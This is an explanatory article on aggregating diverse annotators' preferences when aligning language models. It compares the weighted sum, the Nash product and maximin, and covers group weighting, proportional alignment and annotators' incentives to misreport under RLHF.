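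Using a refusal as the zero point is attractive because it takes neither side on a contested question, and a short standard refusal is easy for annotators to compare with other responses. It also guarantees that no group does worse than it would under a refusal, which rules out always giving A, since that would leave the minority worse off. However, groups that mind refusals less get a better deal. If a group thinks the model should refuse a dangerous request, no answer to that prompt can improve on the group's zero point, so the rule would have to average over many prompts. Refusal still seems easier to defend than the worst policy, whose value depends on which policies are in the pool.

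### Choosing a unit

A weighted sum requires a common unit rather than a zero point. The simplest approach is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then add them up. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this rule from axioms. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions and also require that the social ranking not depend on who has which preferences. This settles the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

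The scale also depends on which of two sets of conditions about context is added. Under the first set, preferences about unavailable options can't affect the ranking. Neither can removing an available option, if each person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options. The resulting scale runs from the worst to the best available option. The second set requires the ranking to be the same whichever options are available, but lets preferences about unavailable options have some influence. The scale then covers every option that could possibly arise.

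Which plan wins can depend on which outcomes the scale includes, as an example that Peitler and Schlag take from David Pearce shows. Four of five children get 1,001 toys under plan x and 1,000 under plan y, while the fifth child dies under x and recovers from a fatal illness under y. If these are the only options on the scale, each child's preferred plan is worth 1 and the other 0, so x wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing and y wins. Rescaling utilities separately for every prompt repeats the mistake of using too narrow a scale, because a choice between two greetings then counts as much as a choice between good and dangerous medical advice.

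A wide scale has its own problem, which is that a group can lose influence when the scale includes a response that is much worse for it. Suppose the two groups in the running example have equal weights, so that the sum selects C. We then add a response that insults the minority and is worth −1 to the minority and 0 to the majority. This doubles the minority's range, so after rescaling, its preferences among A, B and C count half as much, and A beats C by 0.75 to 0.70.

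Other methods use more than the highest and lowest scores. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several of them, mainly as ways to weigh moral theories against one another, though the argument also applies to people. The next table shows their results for three groups that each score ten responses as either 1 or 0. Each number is the gap between a group's scores for its best and worst responses after rescaling, so a larger number means the group has more influence over the choice between those two.

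| What the method makes equal | Group that likes only one response | Group that likes five | Group that dislikes only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average minus worst | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Best minus average | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Variance | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Amartya Sen proposed a version of the second method to show that the 0-to-1 scale isn't the only one that looks fair. The paper tentatively favours equal variance as the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". Unlike the methods based on averages, equal variance treats strong likes and dislikes the same way. It also gives extra influence to people who care about few responses, which seems reasonable because they have no stake in most other choices.

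To calculate a variance, a developer must decide how much each response counts. If every response in the pool counts equally, adding paraphrases can change people's influence. Weighting responses by the reference model's probabilities avoids that, but it can give enormous influence to a group that cares only about something the model rarely produces. If the model produces it once in a thousand responses, the number in the table rises from 3.3 to about 32.

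The paper also rejects rescaling for each decision separately, because the resulting choices can form a cycle. When only two responses are compared, rescaling gives everyone who isn't indifferent the same stake, so adding up utilities amounts to a majority vote, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post on the same research, every method that uses a single scale for all decisions, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator can still be affected by irrelevant options and by lying.

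### Ranking policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to avoid units by using each person's ranking of policies, because the weighted sum is sensitive to each person's scale. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure a policy's rank by the share of all policies, by volume, that the person likes less.

With three responses, we can picture each policy as a point in a triangle whose corners are always giving A, always giving B and always giving C. For each group, always giving C is better than 60% of the policies, measured by area in the triangle. Giving C 75% of the time and A otherwise is better than about 78% of the policies for the majority and 34% for the minority. Multiplying a group's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change these percentages.

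A developer can then apply ordinary voting rules to the ranks. Borda's rule adds up the ranks across annotators and selects A. Quantile fairness, which Alamdari and colleagues' experiments favour, aims to ensure that nobody ranks the chosen policy too low. Maximising the lowest rank selects C. The proportional veto core lets any x% of annotators veto x% of the policies, so the minority can rule out its least-liked 30% of the triangle and the majority its least-liked 70%. The efficient policies that remain give C between 71% and 87% of the time and A otherwise. This range includes the original Nash outcome, although the method used neither a zero point nor a common unit.

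The volumes depend on how we list the responses, so splitting A into ten paraphrases would change the ranks. A bigger obstacle for language models is the number of possible responses. Alamdari and colleagues designed their method for problems with a manageable list of states and actions. If there are 10,000 possible responses and a group's utilities for them have a standard deviation of 0.3, almost every policy gives that group an expected utility within 0.01 of the average. A policy only slightly better than average for the group would then outrank nearly all others, so ranks would hardly distinguish a small improvement from a large one.

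## What does each rule give a minority?

Once the groups' utilities are on a common scale, the utility a minority gets depends on the rule and, under two of the three rules, on the minority's share of the annotators. The table shows the running example at different minority shares, with headcount weights and zero points at 0. Each entry gives the majority's utility, then the minority's.

| Minority's share | Weighted sum | Nash product | Maximin |
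|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.015) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 10% | (1, 0) | (0.90, 0.15) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 30% | (1, 0) | (0.70, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 39% | (1, 0) | (0.61, 0.585) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 41% | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |

Under the weighted sum, A wins until the minority's share of annotators reaches 40%, so replacing two majority annotators with two minority ones can raise the minority's utility from 0 to 0.6. Under the Nash product, the minority's utility rises smoothly, at 1.5 times its share, until the share reaches 40% and the model always gives C. Maximin gives the minority a utility of 0.6 even if it consists of one person.

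### A guaranteed share of the best case

Under the Nash product, a group with weight w gets at least w × M, where M is what the group's best policy is worth to it. The proof assumes that the reachable utilities form a convex set and that no policy is worth less than 0 to anyone.

Let uᵢ be group i's utility at the Nash outcome and yᵢ its utility under any other policy. Convexity lets us take a small step from the first policy towards the second. The logarithm of the product then changes at a rate equal to the sum of wᵢ(yᵢ − uᵢ)/uᵢ over all groups. This rate can't be positive, because the product is already at its maximum. Since the weights add up to 1, it follows that

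w₁y₁/u₁ + … + wₙyₙ/uₙ ≤ 1.

If the other policy is group k's favourite, then yₖ = Mₖ. No term in the sum is negative, so group k's term can't exceed 1. Therefore wₖMₖ/uₖ ≤ 1, which means uₖ ≥ wₖMₖ.

A minority of 30% whose favourite response is worth 1 is guaranteed at least 0.3. It gets 0.45 in the running example because C is available. If A and B were the only useful responses, it would get exactly 0.3, so no stronger guarantee of this kind is possible.

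The inequality in the proof is called proportional fairness. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Frank Kelly's 1997 work on sharing network capacity. The paper reviews a proof that, when every person has equal weight, the proportionally fair lotteries are exactly those that maximise the Nash product. These lotteries also belong to what economists call the core. A policy is in the core if no coalition could do better by controlling the model for a fraction of the time equal to its share of the population and getting nothing the rest of the time. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators could do better this way. Under their alternative policy, each would have at least 100/30 times their present utility, and at least one would have more. Those 30 ratios would add up to more than 100, which is impossible because the inequality limits the sum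 of all 100 ratios to 100.

*Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023) points out that the core's guarantee holds for any demographic, whether someone specified it beforehand or its members simply share opinions. The members don't need identical preferences. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies the case where each person either likes or dislikes each outcome. If 30% of people like the same outcome, the Nash product ensures that they like the selected outcome at least 30% of the time on average, whatever else each of them likes. To get this protection, though, the developer needs a separate set of utilities for every annotator.

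The guarantee depends on the choice of zero point. If the zero point is the reference model's behaviour, some policies have negative utility for some groups, and the proof covers only policies that make nobody worse off than that model. When the reference model always gives A, the minority can gain nothing under such a policy, so the guarantee doesn't help it. Cookson and colleagues study decisions in which every option is a burden, such as where to put a landfill, and show that the theory doesn't carry over by treating costs as negative utilities. Any outcome a coalition might choose would also impose costs on people outside it, so even the definition of the core has to change.

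A share of utility is also different from a share of decisions. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) measures an agent's decision share as the probability that a policy assigns to that agent's favourite options, and proves that maximising the Nash product of utilities can deny an agent its proportional share of decisions. This also happens in the running example, where the minority gets a utility of 0.45 from the compromise, but the model never gives B, the minority's favourite response.

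### The price of protection

Maximin protects a single dissenter even when this makes everyone else worse off. With 99 annotators in the majority and one in the minority, maximin chooses C over A, so each person in the majority loses 0.4 and the dissenter gains 0.6. Aziz and colleagues note that numbers don't matter under the egalitarian rule, which treats a unanimous group exactly as if it contained one person. Removing an annotator who has the same preferences as another therefore doesn't change the result.

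Under maximin, one annotator who is hard to please can dictate the outcome. Suppose one response is worth 0.9 to each of 99 annotators and 0.10 to the hundredth, and another is worth 0.15 to each of the 99 and 0.12 to the hundredth. The hundredth annotator is worst off under every mixture of the two, so maximin maximises that person's utility and always selects the second response. Compared with the first response, each of the 99 loses 0.75 and the hundredth gains 0.02. The Nash product with equal exponents selects the first response.

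Measurement error makes this more likely when every annotator counts as a separate party. If 100 annotators all have the same true utility, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate will on average be about 0.25 too low. Maximin would then follow the annotator whose utility the reward model underestimated most. Averaging annotators in larger groups reduces the error, but it also makes dissenters within a group harder to detect.

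The weighted sum has the opposite weakness. It can give 39% of annotators nothing, as in the running example, but a much smaller group can determine the result if its preferences are strong enough. Suppose 5 of the 100 annotators form the minority and their utilities are 30 times as large as before, so B is worth 30 to them and C is worth 18. The average utility is 0.95 for A, 1.47 for C and 1.50 for B, so the model always gives B and the other 95 people get nothing. This is the right result if B protects those five from serious harm, the sort of case that makes people want to count strength of preference. But it depends on the factor of 30, which comparison labels don't reliably reveal. The factor doesn't affect the Nash product's result, which gives the five people 7.5% of what B is worth to them.

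With more than two groups, maximizing the sum can also sacrifice the interests of people in the middle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally common types of people who want summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type that likes long ones | Type that likes short ones | Type that likes medium ones |
|---|---|---|---|
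| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. Shirali and colleagues criticise DPO for ranking medium summaries first, calling this "mediocrity promotion" because no type strongly favours them. The criticism is fair if the aim is to maximise average utility, but a policy that splits its answers between short and long gives the three types 2, 2 and 0, so a third of people get nothing. Maximin always gives a medium summary, worth 1 to each type. The Nash product gives medium summaries two thirds of the time, and the types get 1.33, 1.33 and 0.67. Whether it is a mistake to favour medium summaries depends on how much the third type's mild preference should count.

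### Who belongs to which group?

The two groups have been taken as given so far, but a developer has to define them. Zhong and colleagues' method takes the groups and their weights as inputs. The next table shows how much the result depends on the choice of groups when 70 annotators prefer A and 30 prefer B.

| How the developer groups the annotators | Weighted sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
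| By preference, with headcount weights | (1, 0) | (0.70, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| By preference, with equal group weights | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| The same, with the minority split into two groups | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.67) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| The same, with the majority split into three groups | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.375) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| By region, where each region has the same 70–30 split | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

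With equal group weights, dividing 30 like-minded people into two groups doubles their total weight relative to the majority's, and the weighted sum then gives them everything. A developer can cause such splits unintentionally by treating each country or religion as a group, which gives more weight to views spread over many small groups. Headcount weights prevent this, because two groups of 15 weigh the same as one group of 30. Maximin is also unaffected, because duplicating a group doesn't change the lowest utility.

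Neither safeguard helps in the last row, where each of two regions contains 35 majority and 15 minority annotators. A, B and C have average utilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 in both regions. A is the best response for each region, so every rule selects it and the minority gets nothing. A rule can protect people whose preferences differ from the rest of their group only if the developer first puts them in a separate group.

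Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the unequally weighted Nash solutions are exactly those that come from copying the players in a symmetric bargain. This supports headcount weights when each annotator is a party. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, used axioms about groups to derive a family of solutions in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least 0. Groups have equal weights when α = 0 and headcount weights when α = 1.

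A developer could choose a value in between, such as α = 0.5. One dissenter among 100 annotators would then have about 9% of the total weight, and the minority's utility under the Nash product would be 0.14 instead of 0.015. But splitting a group in half multiplies its combined power by 2^(1−α), so a group would still gain by splitting if α is below 1, or by merging if α is above 1.

Often the developer doesn't know which annotators belong together and, as noted earlier, anonymous comparisons don't reveal even the average utility. Recording response times can help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a choice as evidence that builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary. People with stronger preferences tend to get there sooner, so the method can estimate the average preference from choices and response times together. It assumes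 that all annotators are equally cautious, since a careful person with strong views could otherwise look like a hasty person with mild ones. The method recovers only the average, which is enough for a weighted sum with headcount weights, but the Nash product and maximin need each group's utilities.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that dividing respondents into finer groups leaves fewer people from whom to estimate each group's preferences. But coarse groups can hide errors. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose a certain option. A model that reverses the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still predicts the correct overall share, 50%.

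People also belong to several groups at once. If a developer treats older people and rural people as two groups, an older rural annotator counts in both. Dividing people by every combination of traits removes the overlap, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, far more than the 40 or so annotators who worked on InstructGPT.

### Measuring distortion group by group

Brodkey and colleagues handle overlapping groups by allowing the model to give different people different answers. A chatbot with user accounts already has information such as settings and memory, so the developer can specify groups in advance and observe which of them each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues define a group's distortion as

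average utility of the group's best fixed policy / average utility the group gets from the trained policy.

A fixed policy here gives everyone the same distribution over answers, and it must stay within a set KL distance of the reference model. Each group's benchmark is the fixed policy that suits that group best. The ratio can fall below 1, because a policy that adapts to users may beat every fixed one. If half of users value only A and half only B, any fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that gives each half its favourite averages 1.

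Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps one candidate distribution over answers for each group. Someone who belongs to three groups gets a weighted mixture of those three distributions. After that person compares two answers, the algorithm updates all three distributions towards the winner and increases the weight of any distribution that did better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

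With enough comparisons, no fixed policy within the KL limit can beat the result by a noticeable margin, on average, in any of the groups. This is the property that defines Nash learning, applied to every group at once. Each group's distortion therefore has the same bound that Nash learning has for the whole population, which is 2.34 when annotators choose their favourite over their least favourite 99% of the time. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Adding more groups requires few extra comparisons, because the error grows only with the logarithm of their number. Smaller groups require more comparisons in total, about 100 times as many for a group with 1% of the population as for a group containing everyone.

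A single policy for all users can't do nearly as well when groups conflict. Suppose A and B are the only useful answers and each group values only its favourite. If the model gives A with probability p, the groups' distortions are 1/p and 1/(1 − p), so at least one must be 2 or more. The Nash product's proportional guarantee limits a group's distortion to at most 1 divided by its weight, which is about 3.3 for a minority of 30%. GLHF avoids the lower bound of 2 by giving the groups different answers, so it doesn't show what to do when everyone should get the same one. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

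Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. For training, they turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison. They measured utility using the ratings of people held out from training. The six overlapping groups included one containing everyone and others based on traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group.

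| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that learned one distribution for everybody left the worst-off group worse off than choosing a coffee at random would have. They raised average utility in the population but lowered it in several groups. The researchers had seen the coffee data before they chose its groups, partly by judgment, so that test may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Neither test involved training a language model, since each policy only chose among four coffees or six prewritten answers.

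### One compromise or a spread of answers?

Fairness can also be measured by how often each group gets its favourite response. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a group as everyone who ranks a given response first. Their condition, population-proportional alignment, requires a method to give each response a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some α above 0. Perfect proportionality, with α = 1, is equivalent to picking an annotator at random and giving their favourite response.

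Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on how many people rank each response first, though they don't give the exact number. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to every rival, so their share of annotators can't exceed A's lowest share in any pairwise comparison. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for every response and make the probabilities proportional to the limits. In the running example with noise-free labels, the limits are 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C, which gives probabilities of 54%, 23% and 23%. A and B each get 77% of their proportional share, so α is 0.77. The method uses no group labels.

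The majority's expected utility is 0.68 and the minority's is 0.37, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 at the Nash outcome. Perfect proportionality would give 0.7 and 0.3, which is no better than the Nash outcome for the majority and worse for the minority. Both policies lose utility because they give B some of the time, whereas mixing A and C serves both groups better. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their condition depends only on favourites, which here leaves out how much everyone likes the compromise.

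No method that uses only pairwise win rates can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. Nash learning always chooses a response that a majority prefers to every other response when one exists, and proportionality rules this out too. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits.

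On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version had an α of 0.49 and won 60% of comparisons against a film picked at random. RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77%, but both had an α of 0 because they never recommended some people's favourites. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated annotators. The proportional version's α was only 0.09, compared with 0 for DPO. On more ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, α rose from 0.13 to 0.14 for groups that differed in expertise and from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that differed in preferred style. There is still little evidence that proportionality carries over to real language models.

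Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, also spread probability over answers, but they start from known opinions. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), trains a model to state a belief before its response, such as "somewhat good job" for a question about the European Union's climate policy. One part of the loss matches the probabilities of these beliefs to survey results. The other applies DPO separately under each belief, so a response supporting one opinion no longer competes with a response supporting its opposite.

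Yao and colleagues took questions from international opinion surveys and had GPT-3.5 write dialogues expressing each answer. They trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Under ordinary DPO, the model's preference for minority responses over rejected ones was negative and kept falling during training, while GDPO raised it. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between surveyed and predicted beliefs for Pythia-2.8B, another small model, where 0 means the two distributions are identical.

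| Training method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the preferred responses | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

GDPO was closest to the surveys in all three countries, and simple imitation was much closer than DPO. For the United States, however, GPT-4o judged that only 58% of the GDPO model's responses expressed the belief the model had just generated. So even when the model's beliefs match the surveys, its answers may not. Yao and colleagues also give an example in which the model's answer expresses an opinion held by 8% of respondents, but one example can't show that the model expresses that opinion 8% of the time.

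Matching a population's opinions makes most sense when the model is meant to represent that population, for example by simulating a survey. Wu and Bodhwani call this distributional pluralism, and distinguish it from Overton pluralism, in which a response covers the range of views, and steerable pluralism, in which the model follows a perspective that someone specifies. If asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, a distributional model might favour broad expansion in half of its answers and keeping current access in a fifth. An Overton response would explain each position to every user.

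If the model spreads its responses to match the 70–30 split, a minority user who asks a question once has a 30% chance of a response worth 1 and a 70% chance of one worth 0. If it always gives the compromise, C, the same user is certain to get 0.6. When the compromise is poor, as D was in the earlier example, a spread can give both groups a higher expected value, though some users will still get the response they like least.

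## Can annotators gain by misreporting?

Every result so far assumes that annotators report their real preferences. But an annotator who cares how the finished model behaves may get a model they like better by lying. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. None of the weighted sum, the Nash product and maximin is strategyproof, and the kind of lie that helps an annotator is different under each.

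### Which lies pay

In the running example, suppose the 70 majority annotators report honestly and the 30 minority annotators agree on a lie. The table shows how each lie changes the model's answers and the two groups' true utilities.

| Rule | Minority's lie | Model's answers | Minority's utility | Majority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, headcount weights | Doubles its scores | A becomes C | 0 → 0.6 | 1 → 0.6 |
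| Weighted sum, headcount weights | Quadruples its scores | A becomes B | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Maximin | Halves its scores | C becomes 62.5% C, 37.5% B | 0.6 → 0.75 | 0.6 → 0.375 |
| Nash product, equal group weights | Reports C as worth 0.45 | C becomes 91% C, 9% B | 0.6 → 0.64 | 0.6 → 0.55 |

Under the weighted sum, annotators can gain by exaggerating. If the minority multiplies its scores by k, the reported sums are 0.7 for A, 0.3k for B and 0.42 + 0.18k for C. C overtakes A once k exceeds about 1.56, and B overtakes C once k exceeds 3.5. A single minority annotator could make C win by multiplying their own scores by 18. Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, but the minority can then report a score of 0.95 for C, which raises C's sum to 0.705, just above A's.

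Maximin instead rewards annotators for understating their scores. If the minority halves its scores, it appears worse off than the majority under C, so the rule mixes in B until both groups' reported utilities are 0.375. The minority's true utility is then 0.75. If it reported a tenth of its real scores, its true utility would be 0.94 and the majority's 0.09.

Rescaling scores doesn't change the policy under the Nash product, so to gain, the minority has to change how its scores compare with one another. If it reports C as worth 0.45, the compromise looks worse for the minority, and the rule adds some B to compensate. The best lie of this kind puts C just above 0.4 and gives the minority almost 0.67. But if both groups report C as worth 0.45, a coin toss between A and B has a higher reported product than C, and each group gets 0.5, less than if both had reported honestly. Under the other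 two rules, the policy stays the same if both groups multiply their scores by the same number.

If the Nash product's zero point is a refusal, the minority can also get a better outcome by pretending to mind refusals less than it does.

Annotators who only compare pairs can't report false scores directly, but they can change their fitted scores by choosing more or less consistently than they normally would. Appearing more certain helps them under the weighted sum, while appearing less certain helps them under maximin. Suppose minority members would honestly pick B over A 91% of the time. They can multiply their fitted scores by 1.56 by picking B 97% of the time, or halve them by picking B 76% of the time, if they adjust their choices on the other pairs to match.

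Annotators can also gain by misreporting under ordinary training on pooled labels. Suppose the minority has 35 members and labels are noise-free, so that A's Borda score is 0.65 and C's is 0.5. If the minority pretends to prefer C to B, C wins all its comparisons with B and its score rises to 0.675. The model then switches from A to C, which the minority prefers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out this kind of incentive when they linked RLHF to the Borda count.

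### Hiding one's caution from an arbitrator

Bargaining theorists have known about this kind of lie since the 1970s. An annotator who reports 0.45 for C instead of 0.6 is in effect claiming to be less afraid of risk, and the tariff example showed that this brings a better deal under the Nash solution.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two people who divide a single good. Each reports a utility function, and an arbitrator applies the Nash solution to the reports. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, summarises the result that each person does best to report the least risk-averse function the arbitrator allows, whatever the other person does. If the arbitrator rules out functions that imply a love of risk, both report utility that rises in proportion to their share, and they split the good equally.

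Gómez then lets people also claim to love risk. They no longer have one best report, many divisions of the goods can be equilibria, and someone who can commit to a report first has an advantage. In one example, a risk-averse person would get a third of the goods if both people were honest. If people can report only risk aversion or risk neutrality, lying raises that share to a half. If they can also claim to love risk, the risk-averse person can get any share from a quarter to a half in equilibrium.

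When there are several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the division can still be reasonable when both people lie. In one kind of equilibrium, they divide the goods as they would if they had equal budgets and bought what they really wanted at market prices. This holds for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, though there may be other equilibria.

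The Nash product also gives an honest party some protection, because the guaranteed share described earlier doesn't depend on the other party's honesty. With equal weights, the honest majority in the running example keeps at least 0.5 whatever the minority says about A, B and C, as long as the minority can't rate any of them below its own zero point. Under the weighted sum or maximin, the same minority could leave the majority with nothing or almost nothing.

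### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that few voting rules remove the incentive to lie. Their result covers rules that turn people's rankings into a single winner, where people may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, it must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

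Language models can vary their answers, so the extension to lotteries matters more here. Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategyproof rule that turns rankings into a lottery must be a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ranking or only ever choose between two fixed outcomes. If the rule must also select a response that everybody ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and selects that person's favourite.

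No annotator can gain by misreporting under a random dictatorship, because a report matters only when that annotator is drawn, and a truthful report then gets them the best result. Random dictatorship is the perfectly proportional rule from the previous section. Its average utility in the running example is 0.58, compared with 0.70 for always giving A.

Gibbard's result covers only rules that use rankings alone. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that nobody has yet described all the strategyproof lottery rules for people with expected utilities. Random dictatorship is one such rule, and they find that more exist when utilities are linear in fixed features.

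Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker goal, which they call population-bounded manipulability. It limits how often a group can get its favourite response by lying, and the limit rises with the group's share of the population. In the strictest version, a group making up 30% of the population can get its favourite at most 30% of the time. Random dictatorship meets this standard, but RLHF and Nash learning fail even the loosest version, because a group smaller than the whole population can make the model always give its favourite.

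Kim and colleagues' own method satisfies a version of the condition. If the minority in the running example claims to rank C last, the method gives B 30% of the time instead of 23%. But the minority is worse off, because the model stops giving C. The condition only limits overrepresentation, so it doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best choice.

### What one liar can do to a trained model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to RLHF. In its model, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Annotators' labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their true weights if they are honest and false weights if they are not.

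The first method examined is Zhong and colleagues', which maximises total utility and is "pessimistic" because it judges a policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. Suppose response a has features (½, ½) and response b has features (¾, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second annotator cares only about the second feature, with weights (0, 1). With honest labels and plenty of data, the model gives a, because its total utility is 1 and b's is ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, reporting (1, −1), the total for a falls to ½ and the model gives b. The first annotator's true utility then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

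The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that applies maximin to groups' learned rewards. Here the second annotator has weights (½, ½). Under honest reports, a is worth ½ to both annotators, while b is worth ¾ to the first and ⅜ to the second, so maximin selects a. After the first annotator lies, a appears to be worth nothing to them, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the rule switches to b. If the policy could mix its answers, maximin would give b 57% of the time, and the lie would still raise the first annotator's true utility from ½ to 0.64.

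A single annotator who lies can also destroy nearly all the value of the model. Suppose there are 100 annotators, and each can report that a response is worth at most 1. Response a is worth about 0.01 to each of 99 annotators, or about 1 in total. Response b is worth almost nothing to anyone, but the hundredth annotator very slightly prefers it, and it has a feature that nobody cares about. If the hundredth annotator claims to value that feature as much as the method allows, b's reported total is slightly higher than a's, so the model gives b and the other 99 get almost nothing.

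This construction works only if the honest annotators care so little that their combined utility is no more than the maximum one annotator may report. If each of them valued a at 0.5, a single liar with the same cap could not change the outcome. The construction is a good argument for limiting how far one annotator's fitted scores can spread, but a poor estimate of the damage a liar would usually do.

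### The price of making honesty safe

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k annotators, the worst-case average utility of any fully strategyproof method is at most 1/k of the best possible, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats the training problem as a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension. Suppose 100 annotators each have a different favourite response worth 1 to them, and all of them value one shared response at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. The shared response has a total value of 99, while each favourite has a total of about 1. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, so it gets about a hundredth of the available value. Rules that choose between two fixed responses don't help, because when there are many possible shared responses, the pair will rarely include the right one.

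Results are better than this for most populations. In the running example, random dictatorship achieved 83% of the highest possible average utility. The bound still means that no method can be strategyproof for every set of preferences and also guarantee a good average.

To do better, we have to restrict the preferences or policies. A classic example is a group choosing a point on a line, where everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Suppose five annotators want answers of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 400 words. If the developer takes the average, honest reports give 180 words, but the annotator who wants 400 can get it by reporting 1,500. If the developer takes the median, the result is 150 words whether that annotator reports 400 or 1,500. They could change the median only by reporting a number below 150, which would make the answers even shorter.

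Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to reward models in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the usual Bradley–Terry fit). The method works in four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each annotator's labels.
2. Draw a confidence region around each fit, containing the weights that the labels leave plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
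4. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The guarantee requires the set of average feature values that policies can reach to be a box, meaning that the model can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. That may be roughly true of warmth and length, but it fails for features such as refusing and giving detailed instructions, since no response can do both.

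In a box, the best policy pushes each feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on whether its median weight is positive or negative. With perfectly known weights, the method is therefore a majority vote on the direction of each feature. An annotator on the winning side has nothing to gain by misreporting, and one on the losing side can only add to the majority by switching. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign, so it doesn't affect the policy.

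Real weights come from a limited number of labels, and an estimation error can flip a direction. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. If each annotator labels n pairs and there are d features, the gain from lying is at most of the order

κ × √(d / n),

ignoring logarithms. Here κ measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the policies that might result. It has to account for every policy, because a lie could steer the model towards any of them. Cutting the possible gain in half takes four times as many labels per person.

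The loss in average utility is at most of the order

√(d / k) + k × √(d / n),

where the second term also depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Because of the factor k, increasing the number of annotators from 10 to 100 would require 100 times as many labels from each of them to keep that term the same. This is an upper bound, so the method may need fewer labels in practice.

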